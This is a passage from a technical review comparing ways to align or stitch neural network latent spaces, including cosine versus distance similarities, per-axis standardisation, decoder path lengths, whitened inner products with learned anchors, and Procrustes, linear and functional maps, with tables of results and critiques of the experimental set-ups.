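| Cosine | Rotation, reflection, rescaling of each embedding | Nothing |
| Euclidean distance | Rotation, reflection, shift | Nothing |
| $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ distance | Shift, reordering of the axes, sign flips | Nothing |
| Cosine after standardising each axis | Shift, reordering and separate rescaling of the axes | Mean and spread of each axis |
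| Straight-line path length through a decoder | Any invertible affine change, if the decoder compensates for it | A decoder |
| Whitened inner product | Any invertible affine change | Mean and covariance of the embeddings |

### Distances instead of angles

*From Bricks to Bridges* compares cosine similarity with three distances. For an embedding $u$ and an anchor $a$, they are

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-a_i)^2}, \qquad L_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |u_i-a_i|, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |u_i-a_i|.$$

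Shifting the space moves the input and the anchor together, so it doesn't change the $L_1$, $L_2$ (Euclidean) or $L_\infty$ distance between them. In the running example, with an input at $(3,4)$ and anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the Euclidean distances are 4.5 and 4.2. Stretching the first axis tenfold changes them to 20.4 and 30.1, which reverses their order. Without the stretching, both $L_1$ distances are 6, but rotating the space by 45 degrees changes them to 5.7 and 4.2. $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ therefore suit spaces whose axes match one to one, perhaps in a different order.

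The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on small images, with five seeds each, and correlated the relative representations across seeds. The similarity function that gave the highest correlation depended on the architecture and the dataset. They saw the same inconsistency among five pretrained vision encoders and seven text encoders, which they compared using CKA. They conclude that these results challenge the assumption that retrained networks differ mainly by angle-preserving changes.

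The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. A high correlation between two sets of distances may reflect little more than agreement about which inputs have unusually long embeddings, since those inputs are far from every anchor. Stitching tests the lists more directly. For this, the researchers used 1,280 random anchors and compared each function with a combination of all four. The combination normalises each list, passes it through a small trained layer of its own, and adds the results:

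$$r_x = \sum_s \tanh\!\big(W_s\,\mathrm{norm}(r^{(s)}_x) + b_s\big),$$

where $s$ runs over the similarity functions. The matrices $W_s$ train together with the decoder and stay fixed during stitching. The table shows a selection of the stitched accuracies. CViT-B/32 and RViT-B/16 are vision transformers, and ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT.

| Encoder and task | Cosine | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_\infty$ | All four |
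| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| CViT-B/32, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| RViT-B/16, Fashion-MNIST | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ALBERT, TREC | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| ALBERT, DBpedia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Graph network, Cora | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

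No function is best in every case, but $L_\infty$ is always worst. On images and text, the combination scores 0 to 0.11 higher than cosine, and many of these gains are about as large as the spread between runs. The improvement is larger on Cora, where the graph networks differ only in their random seed.

The researchers also report a "stitching index" to show how much stitching reduces accuracy. It is the stitched score divided by the score of the same decoder with its own encoder. On Cora, the index is 0.71 for cosine and 1.00 for the combination. It is also 1.00 for $L_\infty$, whose accuracy of 0.12 is no better than guessing among Cora's seven topics. Changing the encoder doesn't reduce the accuracy of a classifier that has learned nothing, so the index is only informative alongside the accuracy.

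The combination can also do worse than cosine alone. When the researchers joined RexNet's encoder to a ViT-B/16 decoder on CIFAR-100, cosine scored 0.50 and the combination scored 0.45. Replacing the sum with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each list, lowered the score to 0.17. After stitching, they retrained only the part of that layer that weights and blends the lists, and accuracy rose to 0.75. Retraining the classifier instead raised it to only 0.52. So the four lists did contain enough information for good transfer, but a decoder trained on one network cannot learn which lists will transfer to another, and stitching that requires retraining afterward is no longer zero-shot.

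### Uneven scaling along the axes

The symmetries of ReLU networks suggest a more specific guess, that the two networks scale their axes differently. García-Castellanos and colleagues therefore standardise each axis before taking cosines. If $\mu$ is the mean of a batch of embeddings and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the axes' standard deviations, the entry for anchor $a_i$ is

$$r_i = \cos\!\big(S^{-1}(u-\mu),\ S^{-1}(a_i-\mu)\big).$$

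Suppose the second network's embeddings are $DPu + h$, where $P$ reorders the axes, $D$ rescales each one and $h$ is a shift. Subtracting the new mean cancels $h$. Each axis's standard deviation is scaled by the same factor as the axis, so dividing by it cancels $D$. Only the reordering is left, and it doesn't change cosines. The method takes little computation because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each axis.

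García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that losing exact invariance to general rotations matters little in high dimensions. They cite a theorem that rotating a random Gaussian vector with $m$ coordinates is approximately the same as reordering its coordinates, with a relative error that shrinks like $\ln m/\sqrt m$. However, the reordering can differ from vector to vector, and preserving the cosine between an input and an anchor requires the same reordering for both.

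When each axis is standardised first, rotating the space can greatly change the cosine between an input and an anchor. Suppose the embeddings have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated axes, and that, relative to the mean, the input is at $(10,1)$ and the anchor at $(10,-1)$. Standardising moves them to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the cosine is 0. If the second network's space is the same but rotated by 45 degrees, both axes have the same standard deviation. Standardising then only rescales the space uniformly, and the cosine is 0.98. The same effect can occur in many dimensions when a few directions hold most of the variance and line up with the axes in only one of the networks.

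The experiment used only 1% of a dataset of English and French Amazon reviews with five possible ratings. García-Castellanos and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained RoBERTa encoders with the conversion to relative representations in place, using 768 English anchors and their machine translations. With standardisation, stitching barely lowered F1 scores. On the English encoder, the French classifier scored 60.2 and the English classifier 60.3. On the French encoder, the English classifier scored 50.1 and the French classifier 51.0.

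When the English classifier used the French encoder, standardisation raised accuracy by about 9 points and F1 by about 19 compared with plain cosine in the same set-up. When the French classifier used the English encoder, both scores rose by 25 to 40 points. But the baseline seems unusually weak. The 19-point gain implies that plain cosine had an F1 of about 31 in the first case, whereas Moschella and colleagues reported 49.2 for a similar combination on the five-rating task.

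The difference may come from fine-tuning whole encoders on little data. García-Castellanos and colleagues found that standardisation did slightly better than absolute representations even within one language, where there is no mismatch between spaces to correct. So part of the gain probably comes from better fine-tuning, and the experiment doesn't show how much standardisation would help two frozen encoders.

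### Tightening the classes during training

García-Castellanos and colleagues also tried to make the networks themselves more alike, by adding a term to the training loss that draws each class into a compact cluster. For each class $c$, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the network of straight edges that connects all the class's embeddings with the least total length. If $w$ runs over the lengths of the edges in that tree, the extra loss is

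$$\mathcal R = \sum_c\ \sum_{w \in \mathrm{tree}(c)} |w - \beta|.$$

This pulls every edge towards the length $\beta$, so isolated members of a class move closer to the rest. The experiment used $\beta = 3$ for both languages, which encourages equally dense clusters in the two networks.

Applying this loss to only the absolute or only the relative representations made performance worse. When it is applied only to the absolute ones, converting them to relative representations may undo its effect, because cosines can merge two clusters that lie in the same direction from the origin. When it was applied only to the relative ones, García-Castellanos and colleagues suspect that the network learned an arrangement of anchors that made the relative clusters look tight while the absolute ones stayed spread out.

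Using both together raised F1 by about 1 point for the French classifier on the English encoder, after an extensive search for the right weights. For the English classifier on the French encoder, F1 rose by 0.7 points, which is less than the spread between runs. The trees slow down training but add no computation to stitching. Even a large gain would be weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the loss changes the embeddings that the researchers then compare.

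### Measuring distance through a decoder

All the functions so far treat the latent space as flat and use only the positions of the embeddings. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* also uses the decoder. It measures the length of a step in the latent space by how much the step changes the decoder's output. This measure is called a pullback metric because it carries distances in the output space back to the latent space.

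Let $J(z)$ be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at a latent point $z$. When ordinary Euclidean distance measures changes in the output, a small step $v$ has length

$$\sqrt{v^\top J(z)^\top J(z)\,v} = \lVert J(z)v\rVert.$$

Adding up the small steps gives the length of a path. The shortest path between two points is a geodesic, and its length is the distance between them.

This ignores any smooth invertible change to the embeddings that the decoder undoes. Suppose the second network's embeddings are $z' = T(z)$, where $T$ is such a change, and its decoder satisfies $D'(z') = D(z)$. Any path in the first space then produces the same sequence of outputs as the corresponding path in the second, so the two have equal length. If $T$ stretches the first axis tenfold, steps along that axis are ten times as long, but the second decoder is one-tenth as sensitive to them. The same holds when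 $T$ bends the space.

Finding a geodesic requires a separate optimisation for every input and anchor, which is too slow for large models. The researchers therefore measure the straight line from the input's embedding $z$ to the anchor's embedding $z_a$. They divide it into $N$ steps, decode each point and add up the changes in the output:

$$L(z,z_a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\lVert D(\gamma_j) - D(\gamma_{j-1})\big\rVert, \qquad \gamma_j = \big(1-\tfrac jN\big)z + \tfrac jN z_a.$$

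With fine enough steps, this can only overestimate the geodesic distance, because the geodesic is the shortest path. It requires about $N$ decoder passes for each anchor and each input.

The shortcut narrows the exact invariance guarantee to affine changes, which combine linear maps and shifts. These turn straight lines into straight lines, so the paths measured in the two networks still correspond. A bend turns a straight line in the first network into a curve in the second, so the straight line measured in the second network is a different path.

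To check the approximation, the researchers encoded 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10 with small autoencoders. For every pair of images, they compared the straight line's energy, a quantity closely related to squared length, with that of a geodesic found by optimisation. The rank correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, and eight steps were enough to exceed 0.99. The two energies therefore give almost the same ordering of pairs, though the lengths themselves may still differ. The researchers warn that the approximation can get worse where the space is strongly curved, typically far from the training data.

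### Results for autoencoders

Path lengths needed far fewer anchors than cosines to match images between autoencoders trained from different seeds. The researchers tested 10,000 images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) came close to 1 on all three. The running time grew from 0.8 seconds with five anchors to 29 seconds with 500.

The researchers then used five anchors to stitch decoders that had never been trained on relative representations. They matched all 10,000 images across the two networks by their lists of path lengths to the anchors, fitted a linear map to the matches, and passed the mapped embeddings to the other network's existing decoder. The reconstructions look nearly perfect, while matching by cosine similarity gives poor ones, though the researchers judged this by eye. Path lengths serve here to find training pairs for the linear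 map, which then translates the embeddings.

Part of the near-perfect MRR may come from both decoders having learned to reproduce the same pixels. With a single step, the formula for $L$ becomes $\lVert D(z) - D(z_a)\rVert$, the pixel distance between two reconstructed images. Two autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs perfectly would give the same distances even if their latent spaces were arranged in unrelated ways. With more steps, $L$ also depends on the path between the embeddings, but the endpoints still decode to the same two images. The cosine baseline doesn't benefit from these shared pixels because it uses only the latent space.

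### Vision models need an added decoder

Pretrained image encoders usually come without a decoder that could supply suitable distances, so the researchers trained a small one for each encoder, leaving the encoder frozen. They tried two designs. The first is an ordinary classifier, with Euclidean distance between its class scores. The second learns to recognise individual images, treating each training image as a class of its own:

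$$p(i\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_i^\top f(x)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(w_j^\top f(x)\big)}.$$

In this training method, called Diet, $i$ is the number of a training image, and cropped or recoloured copies of an image keep its number. The researchers measure path length by the angle between successive values of $f$, the layer before the final scores.

The experiments compared a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), two ViTs and DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. They used 1,000 anchors for ImageNet and 500 for the other datasets. The table shows average MRR over pairs of different models. Each cell gives the symmetrised score followed by the plain score.

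| Dataset | Cosine | Path length, classifier | Path length, Diet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129, 0.080 | 0.047, 0.019 | 0.387, 0.189 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.166, 0.122 | 0.112, 0.046 | 0.445, 0.241 |
| ImageNet | 0.221, 0.210 | 0.412, 0.236 | 0.566, 0.358 |
| CUB | 0.135, 0.089 | 0.280, 0.156 | 0.523, 0.327 |
| SVHN | 0.068, 0.035 | 0.025, 0.013 | 0.314, 0.131 |

The symmetrised score averages the similarity between image $i$ in network A and image $j$ in network B with the similarity between image $j$ in A and image $i$ in B. Computing it requires knowing which images correspond, which is what retrieval is supposed to find out, so the plain scores are a better guide to practical use. They are much lower, but the Diet decoder still scores highest on every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 on ImageNet and 2.4 on CIFAR-10.

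The classifier decoder's output space discards detail, so measuring through it makes two networks look alike mostly in the features the classifier uses. Its lists do worse than cosine at matching individual images on three of the five datasets, but they give higher stitched accuracy on four. In another version, which measured changes in the classifier's probabilities, the plain MRR on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.012. If the lists identified only an image's class, and the 1,000 test images in that class were ranked at random, MRR would be about 0.007.

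Most of the Diet decoder's improvement over cosine similarity probably comes from its learned layer, and less from the geometry of the path. With one step, path length is just the angle between two decoder outputs, and on CUB, using several steps seemed to help only a little. The decoder is also trained on additional images, which cosine similarity doesn't use. It transforms the embeddings before they are compared, so the score describes the encoder and its new decoder together.

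Diet worked better with more training images and stronger alterations to them. With the strongest alterations, training the extra decoder took about 13 minutes per encoder on CIFAR-10 and 53 minutes on CUB. Computing the relative representations for CIFAR-10 then took about 90 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for cosine similarity.

The researchers also matched photographs with captions from Flickr30k, using CLIP's text encoders and a range of image encoders. They left out the altered copies of each image because there is no obvious way to alter a caption to match a cropped photograph. Diet raised the average plain MRR from 0.28 to 0.32. The standard deviations were close to 0.4, so some pairs must have matched very well and others hardly at all.

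### Whitening the space

Svendsen and colleagues make the guess that two spaces differ by an affine map, which allows rotations, shifts and uneven stretches in any direction. They replace the cosine with a whitened inner product,

$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. This equals an ordinary dot product after whitening.

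The proof of invariance is short. Let the second network's embeddings be $x' = Tx + c$, with $T$ invertible. Its mean is $\mu' = T\mu + c$ and its covariance is $\Sigma' = T\Sigma T^\top$. The shift cancels in $x'-\mu' = T(x-\mu)$, so

$$s(x',a') = (x-\mu)^\top T^\top (T\Sigma T^\top)^{-1} T(a-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu) = s(x,a).$$

Unlike cosine, this function also keeps information about length, because doubling an embedding's distance from the mean doubles its whole list.

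An invariance this broad requires many more inputs than dimensions, because with too few, all networks look identical. Suppose a researcher estimates the mean and covariance from only $d+1$ inputs in a $d$-dimensional space, with the embeddings in general position. The whitened inner product of any two different inputs is then exactly −1 in every network (if the covariance divides by the number of inputs).

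To make the estimate more stable, Svendsen and colleagues mix in some of the average variance:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I + \epsilon I,$$

with $\lambda = 0.15$ and a tiny $\epsilon$. They say that this can slightly break the exact invariance. The effect can be larger than that suggests. If a two-dimensional space has variances of 100 and 1, the adjusted whitening gives about 1.08 and 0.12, whereas exact whitening would make them equal. Most of the stretch is gone, but a ninefold difference in variance remains.

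### Anchors as learned mixtures

The second part of the method replaces single anchors with weighted averages, which Svendsen and colleagues call PARAM. They take $K$ inputs as a support set and put their embeddings in the rows of a matrix $X_{\text{sub}}$. The $k$ anchors are

$$\mathbf{A} = P X_{\text{sub}},$$

where each row of $P$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every network uses the same $P$ with its own embeddings of the support set. Gradient descent chooses the weights by minimising a sum of up to four losses:

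- The coverage loss pulls anchors towards clusters of embeddings.
- The orthogonality loss is the average squared cosine between different anchors after whitening, so it discourages redundancy.
- The length loss keeps each whitened anchor's length close to 1.
- The contrastive loss uses paired inputs, and rewards lists from two networks for being similar when they describe the same input and dissimilar when they don't.

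The "single" version of PARAM omits the contrastive loss. The "multi" version includes it and trains on every encoder except the one under test.

As with the prototypes of Hüttebräucker and colleagues, the similarity to an averaged anchor follows from the similarities to its members. Since the weights in row $r$ of $P$ add up to 1,

$$s(x,a_r) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{rj}\,s(x,x_j).$$

A list built from 300 learned anchors is the list for all $K$ support inputs, compressed to 300 numbers by a learned matrix. On CIFAR-100, accuracy levelled off at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 support inputs. The new method therefore uses about 17 to 33 times as many paired inputs as the baseline with 300 random anchors, not counting those that the contrastive loss uses.

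The improvement is large all the same. The table shows average F1 on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories and on Amazon reviews in five languages.

| Task | Absolute, own decoder | Random anchors and cosine, stitched | Single PARAM, stitched | Multi PARAM, stitched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 89.2 | 72.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Reviews | 90.7 | 74.3 | 86.4 | 88.5 |

Stitching across languages is also much more reliable with multi PARAM than with the baseline. Multi PARAM's standard deviation between seeds was below 0.4 for every pair.

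RexNet's encoder now scores about 78 with ViT decoders, up from between 53 and 57 in the baseline and not far below the 81.6 it achieves in absolute coordinates with its own decoder. Its representations already contained the class information. The earlier low cosine scores did reflect a difference between the encoders, but whitening and better anchors can apparently undo most of it.

Agreement on individual images also improves, but is still far from perfect. Between ViT-base and ViT-small, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rises from 0.016 with random anchors and cosine similarity to 0.28 with single PARAM and 0.40 with multi PARAM, out of a maximum of 1.

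Svendsen and colleagues also tested their method on uneven scaling. They trained four MNIST autoencoders in a way that deliberately stretched their latent spaces, then stitched two of them together. The baseline produced unrecognisable digits, while the new method's digits looked almost the same as the original network's. Whitening removes exactly this kind of distortion, so the test confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't show how common such distortions are.

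### Small language models

The most striking results come from four small language models, GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B, whose embeddings have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. Svendsen and colleagues generated 3,300 English sentences from templates and took each model's embedding at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They then tested whether a sentence's list in one model retrieved the same sentence in another.

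With random anchors and cosine similarity, R@1 ranged from 0.33% to 9.94% across the twelve ordered pairs. With PARAM and whitening, it ranged from 81.6% to 95.7%, and the correct sentence was among the top five at least 97% of the time.

Svendsen and colleagues do not state the size of the test set, but it probably had 300 sentences. From Gemma to GPT-2 medium, the baseline's R@1 was 0.33% and its R@5 (the share of sentences whose correct match was in the top five) was 1.67%, with no variation between seeds. These scores match 1 in 300 and 5 in 300. Chance level for R@1 would then be 0.33%, so several of the baseline scores would be at or barely above chance.

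The score was exactly 1 in 300 in every seed, whereas random guessing would succeed a little more often in some seeds than in others. A constant 1 in 300 would result if every sentence retrieved the same neighbour, which is correct for only one sentence. This fits an anisotropic space, where all the lists are nearly alike.

Template sentences may exaggerate the contrast between the methods. They share much of their wording, which would strengthen the common component that harms cosine similarity. They also vary in only a few ways, which could make the remaining differences easier to align. The experiment shows that cosine similarity can fail completely on models whose embeddings correspond, but the success rates might be quite different on ordinary text.

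### Whitening and anchors tested separately

Svendsen and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together, with different numbers of anchors. Learned anchors with whitening always gave the best stitched accuracy. With cosine similarity, learned and random anchors performed about equally well, so Svendsen and colleagues call cosine the primary bottleneck.

Whitening improved MRR considerably, but with random anchors it often gave lower stitched accuracy than cosine similarity did. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that some random anchors lie near the mean and so produce small, noisy inner products. Another likely cause is that whitening amplifies the directions in which embeddings vary least, where noise may make up more of the variation. An anchor that averages many inputs would be less affected by this noise than a single-input anchor.

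The test also puts cosine at a slight disadvantage, because the coverage, orthogonality and length losses all place the anchors according to their whitened positions. Cosine might have done better with anchors optimised for it.

The method is zero-shot in the sense that the test encoder plays no part in training $P$ and the decoder stays fixed after stitching. But the method still involves learning, and the test encoder has to embed the entire support set so that $P$ can combine the embeddings into anchors.

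## Direct comparisons with learned maps

A researcher who has several hundred anchor pairs can also use them to fit a map from one network's embeddings to the other's. In published comparisons, a well-chosen map usually performs better than relative representations once there are about as many pairs as latent dimensions, while relative representations tend to perform better when there are far fewer. Most of these comparisons have flawed set-ups, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

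### Translating one space into another

Relative representations don't work with a decoder that someone has already trained on absolute coordinates. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, avoid this restriction by translating network A's embeddings into network B's native coordinates:

1. If the two spaces have different dimensions, pad the smaller one with zeros.
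2. Standardise each coordinate in both spaces to mean 0 and variance 1, using only the anchors to compute the statistics.
3. Fit a map on the anchor pairs.
4. For a new input, standardise A's embedding, apply the map, undo B's standardisation and pass the result to B's decoder.

They tried four kinds of map. The affine map is any matrix plus a shift, which they fitted by gradient descent. The linear map has no shift and comes from least squares. If the rows of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ now hold the standardised anchors, and $\mathbf{A}$'s anchors span the space, it is

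$$M = (\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B}.$$

The orthogonalised map is the orthogonal matrix nearest to $M$. Procrustes alignment instead finds the best orthogonal matrix directly.

The test used six frozen image encoders and a similar number of text encoders, with about as many random anchors as latent dimensions. The decoders were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with flat boundaries. The table shows average accuracy over all encoder–decoder combinations.

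| Task | Own decoder | Relative | Affine | Linear | Orthogonalised | Procrustes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
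| TREC (question types) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Procrustes beats relative representations on every task, by 8 to 50 points. But relative representations score far lower here than in the original experiments, where, for example, stitched classifiers averaged an F1 of 80.5 on DBpedia. The encoders and the type of decoder differ from those in the original experiments, and some of the SVMs are weak even with their own encoders. There is no score for a relative decoder with its own encoder, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from stitching and how much from SVMs that never learned the task well from cosines.

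Standardisation doesn't explain the gap. Maiorca and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings scaled to length 1, as in relative representations. The average score for Procrustes fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 for images and from 0.68 to 0.65 for text.

The linear map scores below Procrustes on all nine tasks, although every rotation is also a linear map. With about as many anchors as dimensions, least squares can fit almost every anchor pair exactly, including the noise. A rotation is more constrained, so it fits less of the noise. The affine map has the most freedom but does about as well as Procrustes, probably because gradient descent stopped before fitting the noise. Because the rotations do well, Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the true relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal. That may be right, but the rotations could also score higher because they overfit less.

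Maiorca and colleagues' experiment with autoencoders supports this second reading. They used 1,000 anchors for codes of 500 numbers, or two per dimension. The affine map brought translated codes closest to their targets on all four image collections, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Procrustes. All four maps gave similar reconstruction errors. The researchers conclude that autoencoders differ by more than a rotation. They did not include relative representations in this test.

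They also stitched text encoders to image classifiers, using news articles and their photographs as anchor pairs. Some image classifiers did better on translated text than on the photographs they had trained on. The articles presumably contained more information about the topic than the photographs did, so a high stitched score can reflect an encoder that captures more about the topic as much as a close match between the spaces.

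### When a general linear map does better

Lähner and Moeller (2024), in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, argue that rotations are too restrictive. They trained autoencoders on MNIST with codes of 2 to 100 numbers and transferred codes between separate training runs. Their rigid map allows a rotation and a shift, and their linear map allows any matrix.

They tested relative representations in two forms. In one, they kept the ordinary encoder and trained a new decoder on its relative representations. In the other, they trained the whole autoencoder with the conversion in place. The table gives the reconstruction error after transfer (lower is better) for one choice of anchors at each code size.

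| Code size, anchors | No transfer | Rigid map | Linear map | Relative, new decoder | Relative, trained throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 50 | 0.646 | 0.889 | 0.810 | 0.848 | 0.700 |
| 10, 100 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.554 | 0.618 | 0.577 |
| 30, 300 | 0.483 | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.548 | 0.504 |
| 50, 200 | 0.476 | 0.542 | 0.490 | 0.813 | 0.499 |
| 100, 300 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.496 | 0.495 |

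The linear map had the lowest error in seven of the ten combinations of code size and anchor number, and autoencoders trained with relative representations throughout had the lowest in the other three. The new-decoder version is the fairer comparison because it uses the same encoders as the maps. It beat the rigid map in six combinations but never beat the linear one. At code size 50, one autoencoder that transferred badly to all the others caused the new-decoder version's high error and also raised the rigid map's error.

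These results are compatible with the success of Procrustes on pretrained encoders. Lähner and Moeller used at least two anchors per dimension, which makes least squares less sensitive to noise. They also tested autoencoders, for which Maiorca and colleagues also found rotations too restrictive.

Lähner and Moeller then transferred codes between a convolutional autoencoder and a fully connected one on Fashion-MNIST. With codes of 100 numbers and 200 anchors, errors without transfer were about 0.05. The linear map gave errors of 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, and the rigid map gave 0.36 and 0.71. Relative autoencoders trained throughout had errors of 0.25 and 0.30. The new-decoder version had errors of 0.71 and 0.75, which Lähner and Moeller say could be due to a bug they could not find.

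They also describe the original relative representations as lists of Euclidean distances. Moschella and colleagues used cosines, so this baseline may not be the standard method. They also object that such lists change when a linear map stretches the space, which is true of both distances and cosines. Svendsen and colleagues later removed that weakness with their whitened similarity.

### Through relative coordinates and back

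The pseudoinverse method described earlier, which Maiorca and colleagues introduced in 2024 as inverse relative projection, also reuses existing decoders but doesn't search for a best-fitting map. Its full steps are as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of A's anchors from the embedding and scale the result to length 1.
2. Compute its cosines with A's anchors, after centring and scaling them in the same way.
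3. Multiply this list by the pseudoinverse of B's anchor matrix.
4. Rescale the result to a length typical of B's centred anchors, then add the mean of B's anchors.

Losing the embeddings' original lengths seems to do little harm to classifiers. Maiorca and colleagues found that the lengths cluster around a single mean in each image encoder they examined. When they set every embedding to the same length and varied that length, small classifiers with common activation functions kept their accuracy.

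Step 3 depends on pruning nearly parallel anchors, as described earlier. Maiorca and colleagues repeat this pruning from eight random starts. In their test on TREC, accuracy was highest with a small set of anchors that had a stable inverse.

The table compares inverse relative projection with the Procrustes results above. Each cell gives stitched accuracy followed by the accuracy of decoders with their own encoders. The two papers use different sets of encoders, so the comparison is rough.

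| Task | Inverse relative projection | Procrustes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.72, 0.88 | 0.81, 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.96 |
| TREC | 0.73, 0.87 | 0.79, 0.87 |

Procrustes keeps more of the original accuracy on every task, especially on CIFAR-100. Inverse relative projection still does far better than the relative baseline from 2023, which scored 0.50 on MNIST and 0.36 on TREC.

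Algebra suggests that the 2023 baseline understates what relative representations can do. (This derivation follows from the definitions and doesn't come from a published source.) Suppose a linear classifier gives a class the score $w^\top r$ for a relative representation $r$. In network B, $r = \mathbf{B}y$, so the same classifier in B's native coordinates has the weights $v = \mathbf{B}^\top w$. If training penalises the size of $w$, as it does in an SVM, then $w = \mathbf{B}u$ for some $u$, because any other component would make $w$ larger without changing a score. When B's anchors span its space, the stitched score for an input $x$ from network A is

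$$w^\top\mathbf{A}x = u^\top\mathbf{B}^\top\mathbf{A}x = v^\top(\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A})x.$$

The right-hand side is what $v$ would give after inverse relative projection. With a linear classifier and the same anchors, the two methods are therefore equivalent, except that training on cosines may produce a different $v$. So the large difference between their scores probably comes from centring, anchor selection, encoder choice and classifier training.

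Both methods still depend on the rotation assumption, since $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$ gets stretches wrong, as explained earlier.

Maiorca and colleagues also translated sentence embeddings between encoders for different languages. Translated embeddings of Spanish, French or Japanese sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the English encoder's embeddings of the same sentences. Embeddings of different English sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with each other, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

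### Starting from a handful of anchors

In *Latent Functional Maps*, Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on the same word vectors as the original experiments, with 2 to 300 anchors. They scored retrieval on 18,000 words, separate from the 2,000 they used to fit their own method. The table shows mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

| Anchors | Relative | Procrustes | Linear | Affine | Functional map, then Procrustes |
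| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With 50 anchors, relative representations score 40 points higher than Procrustes, but Procrustes overtakes them somewhere between 150 and 200 anchors. The linear map's score drops sharply at 300 anchors. Because the word vectors have 300 dimensions, least squares can only just fit every anchor pair exactly at that point, and small disagreements between the networks can produce very large entries in the matrix.

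The last column uses functional maps, which come from computer graphics, where they match the surfaces of three-dimensional shapes. A functional map connects patterns of values over two sets of points without first matching individual points. Fumero and colleagues apply it as follows.

1. In each network, take the embeddings of the same 2,000 words and link each word to its 300 nearest neighbours.
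2. Compute the 50 smoothest independent patterns over each network of links, meaning patterns in which linked words tend to have similar values. These are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.
3. For each anchor, record every word's distance from it along the links, and write these distances as a mixture of the 50 patterns.
4. Find the $50\times50$ matrix $C$ that best converts the mixtures in one network into those in the other.
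5. Use $C$ to match all 2,000 words, then fit a Procrustes alignment to the matches.

If $F_A$ and $F_B$ hold the mixtures for the anchors, step 4 minimises

$$\lVert CF_A - F_B\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Lambda_B C - C\Lambda_A\rVert_F^2$$

plus a further penalty. $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ hold the eigenvalues, which measure how rough each pattern is. The second term discourages $C$ from matching a smooth pattern in one network with a rough one in the other. If distances along the links are the same in both networks, the correct $C$ satisfies this condition.

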